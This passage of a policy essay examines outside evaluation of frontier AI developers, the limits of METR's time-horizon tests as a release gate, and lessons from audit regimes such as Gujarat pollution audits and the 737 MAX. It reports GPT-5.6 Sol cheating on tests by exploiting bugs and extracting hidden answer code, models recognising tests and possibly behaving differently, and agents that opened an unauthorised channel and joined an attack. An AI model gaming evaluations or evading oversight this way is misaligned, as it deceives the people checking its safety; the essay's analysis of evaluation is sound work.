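Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its six people will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that hard testing does not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. These are close to the claims Cotra wants from companies, because each is specific enough for evidence to count against it.

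Apollo will publish two reports, each including any questions it could not assess. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Under a stricter rule, Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning, for instance, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

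Requiring confirmation is reasonable, since one employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. But giving OpenAI the decision also lets it block accusations that are true. Apollo could instead seek a second witness or print the company's denial.

METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the reinforcement-learning run it will examine, subject to the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. In its proposal, METR said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

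The other two agreements are narrower or vaguer. Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to internal models and systems, a phrase that could cover almost any level of access. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI's reported interest shows how easily an evaluator could become part of the company it examines.

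### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical infeasibility or intellectual property. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

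OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which calls only for work with an external auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. OpenAI has called the agreements a first phase.

The critics are right about OpenAI's current terms. An ordinary employee can choose which colleagues to approach, and METR's staff at Anthropic can do roughly the same. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge without setting a date, so OpenAI can still keep its promise in a later phase, but nobody outside the company can make it do so.

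### The dismissals in October

Evaluators who may question employees learn little if those employees are afraid to answer, so OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October matters for outside evaluation. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators.

Both explanations could be true. If the two men told evaluators something that OpenAI regarded as confidential, the company could call it a breach of the rules even if they saw it as helping a safety review. Whether the dismissals were fair would depend on what they shared, whether the evaluator already had permission to know it, and how clear the rules were. These details aren't clear from the public statements, so neither retaliation nor misconduct has been established.

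Whichever account is right, someone at OpenAI who knows about a safety problem now has reason to worry that they could lose their job for talking to an evaluator. If OpenAI also chooses whom evaluators interview, an employee who wants to volunteer information may have no safe way to do it. Anthropic has told its staff that they can speak to METR's team much as they would to a colleague, which should make them less nervous. But this is still company guidance, and it helps employees only if managers continue to honour it.

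### Terms that a law could fix

While an agreement is in force, its terms presumably bind the developer, so Anthropic could not suppress a METR finding just because it was embarrassing. The developer still decides almost everything else, including whom to invite, how many people to admit, which models and staff they see, and whether to renew the agreement. Anthropic's three tiers are company policy, so Anthropic could rewrite them or leave an evaluator in the lowest one indefinitely.

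The right to publish would be the easiest problem for a law to fix. The law could let evaluators publish without approval, limit redactions to named categories and require each report to disclose which conclusions depend on missing evidence. An official or a judge could settle disputes between developers and evaluators over redactions. To prevent engagements from ending quietly, the law could also require developers to tell a regulator when each one begins and why it ends.

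A law could protect secrets by limiting who sees the full evidence instead of making all of it public. The FRONTIER Act would treat audit reports this way. If similar rules had covered METR's assessment of Anthropic, people outside both organisations could have checked its conclusions without giving competitors a guide to faster research. The government would have to protect the material from leaks, which are a real risk with information this valuable.

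Employees need legal protection too. A statute could let evaluators choose whom to interview and ban retaliation against staff who answer them honestly. It would have to specify what employees may share and through which channel, so that it would not protect someone who passed trade secrets to a competitor. A court or labour agency could then examine the facts in a case like the one at OpenAI.

The kind of help METR received during the acceleration assessment would be much harder to compel. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers collected data, ran analyses and explained them over many meetings. A reluctant developer could hand over every document the law required and assign a lawyer to answer questions. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and an evaluator working only from the documents might have stopped at its first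 answer.

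## Whether current tests can support a pass-or-fail decision

Even if a law gave evaluators full rights to access models and publish their findings, they could still lack a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. Evaluators who only advise can describe a doubtful result and let readers weigh it, but gatekeepers have to turn that result into a pass or a fail. A company that stands to lose months of sales will look hard for faults in the test.

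### What a gate needs from a test

A pass-or-fail decision needs a limit that everyone knows before testing starts. The thresholds in the gpt-oss review would not qualify, because OpenAI kept them private and no outsider could tell which result would have crossed them. A second competent team testing the same model would also have to put it on the same side of the limit.

Even a repeatable test makes mistakes, so a regulator needs to know how often the test passes a dangerous model and how often it stops a safe one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would let one dangerous model through and stop 18 models, half of them safe. Nobody knows the real rates. To measure them, researchers would need a large collection of models already known to be safe or catastrophically dangerous, which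 they don't have.

The score must also be evidence about real-world harm. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that whether an evaluation is adequate depends on how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who can access it. The same score might therefore justify blocking an open-weight model but not one that a developer offers to a few vetted customers.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 50-hour limit

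METR's time horizon looks like a good candidate for a gate because it is a single number with an intuitive meaning. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and reads off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A simple curve of this kind is

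p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If k is 1 and the horizon is 50 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of 12.5-hour tasks and still on 20% of 200-hour tasks. So a model just under a 50-hour limit could sometimes complete work that takes a person five weeks.

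GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, and a regulator that set a limit of, say, 50 hours would have had to choose which calculation to use.

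| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Outcome with a 50-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail, though the interval includes 50 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Fail |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, so the outcome depends only on the scoring rule. This holds for any limit between about 12 and 70 hours. All three estimates would fail a 10-hour limit, but that limit would also have stopped Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours and Anthropic had been selling since February.

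METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. That makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work as intended, but a gate that used this rule would reward cheating, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score and passes more easily. Counting these attempts as successes can overstate a model's skill, crediting it with a week's worth of programming skill when it has only found a bug that no real project would contain. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the resulting estimate has a very wide interval.

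A regulator could decide in advance how to score cheating and set a separate limit on it. The regulator would still depend on the evaluator to catch the cheating, since undetected cheating counts as success under any scoring rule. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so two careful teams could test the same model and get different results.

### Measurement error and METR's November update

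Even without cheating, test results can be very uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find the limit of a model's abilities, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with little evidence of where that limit was.

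The human times are uncertain too. METR bases a task's length on the average time of the people who completed it, and uses estimates for tasks that nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data with that uncertainty included, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

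An error of that size hardly affects estimates of how quickly AI is improving, because it shifts the whole trend line up or down. But it could decide whether a model passes a gate. A model with a measured horizon of 30 hours might have a true horizon of 13 or 69 hours, so it could be on either side of a 50-hour limit. METR's best-known measurement is therefore much better evidence about the trend than about whether one model has crossed a limit.

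On 20 November METR published an update that tried to extend the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research, which the rest of its title describes as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection. It also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. METR kept the same method for the main chart, in which models attempt tasks and METR ranks the tasks' difficulty by how long they take people.

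METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months, compared with the seven months METR had found over a longer period. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 11.3 hours to 50 in under nine months, so evaluators would keep needing longer tasks. But longer tasks cost more to test on people. If METR has to estimate how long they take instead of timing someone, its measurements will involve more guesswork in the part of the scale that a limit on advanced models would use.

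The models did worse on judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if a design can clear the bar without being useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

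Such results would be hard to use for a pass-or-fail decision. One expert could reasonably judge a design "borderline above the bar" while another judged it borderline below, and a company could spend months disputing which was right. Using only tasks that a computer can score would avoid the dispute, but those tasks would not test the judgement that an AI system would need to run research by itself.

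Other measures have also become harder to use. METR has run studies comparing how quickly programmers work with and without AI. Many programmers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes (METR, 2026).

### From a score to harm

In real work, models do much worse than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, but a horizon of 11.3 hours would suggest success on well over half. The rate also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

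In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from figures like these that the famous charts mislead people about both present abilities and future growth. He blames a selection effect, because tasks that a computer can score tend to be tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a similar criticism and adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR itself had listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. For example, few include a penalty for mistakes, and none involves working or competing with other agents.

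If Naam is right, a gate based on time horizons would stop models that are less capable than they look. That seems likely for automating research, but it may not hold for hacking, where the attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again. A model that succeeds 35% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 88% of the time. A 35% success rate could therefore be enough for someone who needs to break into one system, even though it is poor for a company that needs reliable work.

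A test of a single model may miss what happens when many copies work together. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, for example, joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, told NPR "It's a mess" and said that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system and then several agents.

Even evaluators with deep access cannot always reach a clear conclusion. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so if the law had set a limit of two, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic exceeded it, even though its assessment was the most thorough of its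 kind.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo warned that such a model may behave more safely than usual or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. In June, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had the raw text of the model's reasoning, which made this easier to notice.

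METR did not set out to measure how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, and the observation doesn't show it. But an example shows why evaluators worry. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would misbehave in only 2% of tests and pass under a 5% limit. Running ten times as many tests would make the evaluator more confident in the 2% figure without correcting the underestimate.

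Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, though, sees fairly strong evidence that present systems do not game tasks to serve any long-term goal beyond the task. Cheating to get a good score makes measurement harder, but it is much less dangerous than a plan to pass every safety test and act differently afterwards.

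Evaluators can discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested, but this creates the same problem METR had with Sol, where excluding the suspect attempts also removed the most informative data. They can also make tests look more like ordinary use, or study records of the model's real work, though those records belong to the developer and there are a great many of them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

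The investigation after the July attack shows how hard it is to read such records. The three-person team from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site. METR reported in August that the agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

To read all of that in six days, three people would each have to read nearly 3,900 items a day, or about eight a minute for eight hours. The exchanges were also only part of what the agents did, so the team relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, despite its doubts about their judgement.

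People can check a sample of what the AI agents report, but a sample can easily miss rare events. If one message in a thousand revealed something important, the whole collection would contain about 70 such messages, and a random sample of 500 would include none of them about 61% of the time. The analysing agents can search for specific things much more easily than people can, but someone has to know what to ask for, so unexpected kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find this way.

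The three investigators still learned a good deal about how the agents behaved, but they were explaining an attack that everyone knew had occurred, which gave them a place to start. An evaluator deciding on a release would have to search similar records for a danger that might not be there, and six days would be a very weak basis for signing a statement that it wasn't.

### Evaluators, developers and releases

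METR is probably the best-placed private evaluator, but it already can't keep up with public releases. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its limited capacity may lead it to publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model entirely. An advisory evaluator can skip a model, but if the law required the evaluator's consent, every skipped model would have to wait or be released untested.

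The embedded teams need many more people. METR has six staff inside Anthropic. Placing teams of that size at all six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, but METR's website listed only 27 technical staff in November. The other few dozen evaluators in the world could supply some of the staff, though many specialise in one field, and a team that tests biological capabilities can't simply take over an inquiry into automated research.

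Money would not quickly solve this, because METR lacks researchers. The $71 million in commitments it announced in August would pay about 140 people, four times its staff at the time, for a year if they all earned its highest advertised salary and it had no other costs. According to Business Standard, METR's most immediate concern is that the number of people able to evaluate these systems independently is not growing fast enough.

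Evaluators also get little time with each model. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but received four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

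Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies have all the bargaining power, and he wants the law to say how extensive evaluations must be. If the law required 20 working days per model, one team would have needed 16 weeks to evaluate the four Gemini 4 models that Google released in about five weeks. A legal minimum would protect evaluators from being rushed, but it would also make the shortage of evaluators more obvious. A regulator could ease that shortage by requiring a full evaluation only when a model differs substantially from one that has already passed, if it could define a substantial difference.

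### Procedures and safety cases where scores fail

Supporters of a gate can reply that other safety regimes also began with weak measurement. German boiler inspectors, for instance, became expert by inspecting boilers, and waiting for a perfect AI test might delay a law until after a catastrophe. This is a good reason to start testing early, but a weaker reason to let the first tests decide whether a model passes, because AI evaluators learn less from experience than boiler inspectors did. When a boiler exploded soon after an inspection, the inspector knew he had missed something. AI evaluators may not get such clear feedback, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and what evaluators learn from this year's models may not apply to next year's.

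A gate could avoid the problem of scores by checking procedures instead. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it found three of OpenAI's practices reassuring. OpenAI monitored internal use extensively, told METR about incidents, and avoided training the model against its written reasoning, because such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. An auditor with access to staff and records could check each practice and reach a fairly clear yes or no. Two auditors would probably agree more often about whether monitoring was running than about whether a model was dangerous.

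As with the Illinois audit, though, a pass would show only that the developer had looked for problems in the agreed way, not that the model was safe. The list of procedures would need regular updates, since a company has little reason to do more than it requires.

A safety case would require more of the developer than a list of procedures does. METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembled a safety case. METR had earlier concluded that small improvements beyond GPT-5 were very unlikely to bring the dangers it was studying unless there was a dramatic break in the trend. It then assessed whether the new model was one of these small improvements, and extended its forecast to the following six months. The decision did not have to depend on a single score, and the forecast gave some warning about models that did not exist yet.

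The argument depended on the assumption that the trend would hold. METR later found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast after October 2025, so a sudden change is realistically possible. A regulator that accepted such a case would want to specify in advance which findings would invalidate it, such as a jump in several benchmarks at once or a serious incident inside the company. Someone would have to keep watching for those findings after the model passed.

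## What mandated private inspection did in other industries

Inspectors who have a good test can still file false reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measured factories' pollution with standard equipment, but routinely reported that plants over the legal limit were within it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used a randomised trial to test whether different terms of employment would make the auditors more honest. Their trial is the strongest evidence on required audits from any industry.

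### The Gujarat trial

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution standards. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent its readings to the state regulator. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for inaccurate reports.

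Audit prices suggested that the system wasn't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the trial, cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors business.

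The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which averaged 45,000 rupees.
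- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of the plants, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

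The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the new terms applied, so better firms joining the trial can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. But the average plant whose waste water had no further treatment was discharging 191 milligrams per litre, so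 even a large reduction could leave it far above the limit.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was over the limit by less than half. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

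The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the reduction, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Under both the old and new terms, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

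The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. They argue that the parts depended on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would keep winning work despite occasional repeat checks. Without checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee and change nothing.

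### Credit ratings before 2008

The banks that packaged mortgages into securities usually chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank that disliked its likely rating could go to another agency. Regulators had written ratings into their rules, so banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and some funds could buy little else. Many buyers relied on a triple-A rating and did little analysis themselves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

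An honest forecaster could also have missed the fall in house prices, so that figure does not by itself prove bias. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

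In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings up front, which made it harder for a bank to pay only for a rating it liked. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services agencies could sell to the companies they rated, and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, but the final law only required a study of the idea.

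Credit rating is the closest of these cases to AI in one respect, because rating agencies were forecasting rare failures in new products and nobody could check the forecasts until the failures occurred. The financial comparison is weaker, because METR takes no fees from developers and an AI evaluator handles a few models a year, while the agencies rated thousands of securities.

### Company auditors after Enron

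In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so a partner who challenged the accounts risked losing both. The large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and no public body routinely inspected their audits.

After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit board to approve, investigate and fine the firms that audit listed companies. The act also limited the consulting work that auditors could do for their clients and gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of the client's independent directors. Three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

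After two decades of regular inspections, the board still finds enough weak work to make them necessary. In 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, inspectors found at least one serious gap in the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. However, they deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts are wrong.

Accounting has detailed public rules, but Enron still exploited gaps in them. An AI developer's own safety framework is much looser, and the developer can rewrite it, which no company can do with accounting law.

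### PIP's breast implants

In the European Union, a maker of high-risk medical devices needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a national government has approved to assess such devices. The manufacturer pays for the assessment and can choose among qualified notified bodies across the EU. TÜV Rheinland, one of the German companies that grew out of boiler inspection, assessed the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP.

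PIP secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so the company had time to hide the evidence. The inspectors did not test the implants or examine the business records that could have revealed what PIP was buying. French authorities halted sales in 2010, when several hundred thousand women around the world already had PIP implants.

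The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had placed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore skip the checks most likely to expose the fraud without automatically breaking the law. EU rules adopted that year require an unannounced visit at least once every five years, tests of product samples and closer government supervision of notified bodies.

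The tougher rules also contributed to a shortage of approved bodies. In 2023 the EU postponed its 2024 deadlines, in some cases to the end of 2028, so that devices already in use could stay on the market. A government that raises the standard for inspectors may have fewer of them for several years, which would be a serious problem in AI, where inspectors are already scarce.

Inspectors must also make sure that the product they examine is the one on sale. ARC, too, tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one released, though OpenAI was open about this. The comparison with implants is weaker for the test itself, because a laboratory could identify the wrong silicone in a single implant, but no similar test can show that an AI model is dangerous.

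### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei holds up as a model for AI, authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to assess parts of a new aircraft's design on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. At Boeing, these employees legally acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them. The House transportation committee later published results from a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived possible "undue pressure" in this role.

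The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could repeatedly push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change when they certified the aircraft. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, prohibited interference with those employees' work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

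The FAA already had the power to refuse to certify the aircraft, but it didn't fully understand the system it was approving and had handed much of the assessment to people who depended on Boeing. A government agency with power over AI models could end up in the same position if it relied on developers' own staff for technical findings. METR's embedded evaluators are more independent than Boeing's authorised employees were, because METR employs and pays them. But the FAA had decades of crash investigations and detailed design rules to draw on, and METR has nothing comparable.

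### Resident examiners in large banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. According to Clubic, the company reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does.

Bank examiners can demand records on behalf of a supervisor with legal powers. Banks fund one of the main American supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), through levies, but they cannot choose their examiners or withhold the levy after a harsh report. They could, however, switch regulators by changing their legal status, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved from the OCC to a regulator with a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that regulator.

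Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for the first phase of its work. Clubic reports that Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for evaluation. That would make the arrangement more like bank supervision, though the evaluator would still lack a supervisor's powers.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks METR's team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He expects METR's people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, but he would still rather have them there than not.

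The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 OCC staff were stationed at JPMorgan Chase. That is 18 times the size of METR's team of six, but JPMorgan had around 260,000 employees, or nearly 2,400 for each examiner. Six evaluators would match that ratio at a company of about 14,000 people, so headcount is a poor argument on its own. A large team can also look in the wrong place. None of JPMorgan's examiners was stationed in the investment office that lost more than $6 billion that year.

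Supervisors also try to stop examiners from getting too close to a bank. The OCC normally moves the lead examiner of a large bank after five years, and federal law stops senior examiners from taking a job at the bank for a year after they leave the agency. California's legislature dropped a similar one-year rule for AI auditors. METR would find regular rotation difficult because it has few staff, and each newcomer would have to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues recognise this drawback of rotation in other industries and suggest longer assignments where inspectors need time to get to know a client.

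Public employment did not protect bank examiners from capture. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. He found that its staff had been too deferential to banks and reluctant to challenge colleagues. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the Fed later hired and assigned to Goldman Sachs, said the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Beim's review is better evidence, because the Fed commissioned it and had no obvious reason to want an unflattering result.

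### Selection, payment and rechecking

| Inspection | Who chose the inspector | Who paid | Who rechecked the work | How others used the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Almost nobody | The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineering colleges | The regulator had reliable reports to act on |
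| Credit ratings before 2008 | Issuer | Issuer | No public body, routinely | Investors and regulators often relied on the rating |
| Company audits before 2002 | Client | Client | Other accounting firms | Investors relied on the audited accounts |
| PIP implants | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Government supervisors, to a limited extent | The certificate opened the EU market |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA authority | Boeing | FAA, in part | The FAA relied on many of the findings |
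| Large banks | Public supervisor | Levies or central bank funds | The supervisor's managers | The supervisor could order changes |

In every private scheme except the reformed one in Gujarat, the inspected company paid for the work and had a large say in choosing the inspector. After the scandals, governments added outside checks, limited side business and tightened supervision, but companies mostly continued to hire their own auditors, rating agencies and notified bodies. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not directly hire its auditor. Gujarat is therefore unusually informative about selection and payment, but almost nobody has tried such a reform for long.

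An unreliable certificate does the most damage when people trust it. Gujarat's regulator knew the audits were poor and largely ignored them, so the false reports probably misled few officials. Buyers of triple-A securities trusted the ratings far more and put far more money at risk because of them. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's findings was also dangerous because airlines and passengers assumed the government had checked the aircraft thoroughly.

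### Where inspection reduced harm

Inspection can also work well. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection, and compared them with similar workplaces it had not chosen. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the researchers found no measurable loss of jobs or sales. These inspectors were public employees who could issue fines, so the result is stronger evidence for compulsory inspection in general than for private inspection.

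The Gujarat trial is the better evidence for private inspectors. The plants' owners and equipment and the regulator's powers stayed the same, but better audits led to cleaner water. In both places, inspectors reported to an agency that could punish violations.

Both groups of inspectors also had settled standards. California's inspectors could look up whether a machine needed a guard, and Gujarat limited airborne particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney. Current AI tests provide much less certainty, so better terms of employment could remove an evaluator's reason to distort a result, but they wouldn't make the correct result any clearer.

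Paying AI evaluators an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could do harm. In Gujarat, agreement with a second reading was a good sign of accuracy because both teams used the same method to measure something well understood. Two AI evaluators who use the same flawed test could agree and both be wrong. If their pay depended on agreement, an evaluator who noticed an unfamiliar danger would have a reason to keep quiet.

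Random assignment would also be difficult in AI, because there might be only one or two qualified evaluators to draw from for a subject such as automated research. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the trial, and the researchers could assign them to hundreds of broadly similar plants. A small market can encourage good work, because each evaluator has a valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues warn that, in recent American history, even very concentrated audit markets did not keep reporting reliable without public oversight.

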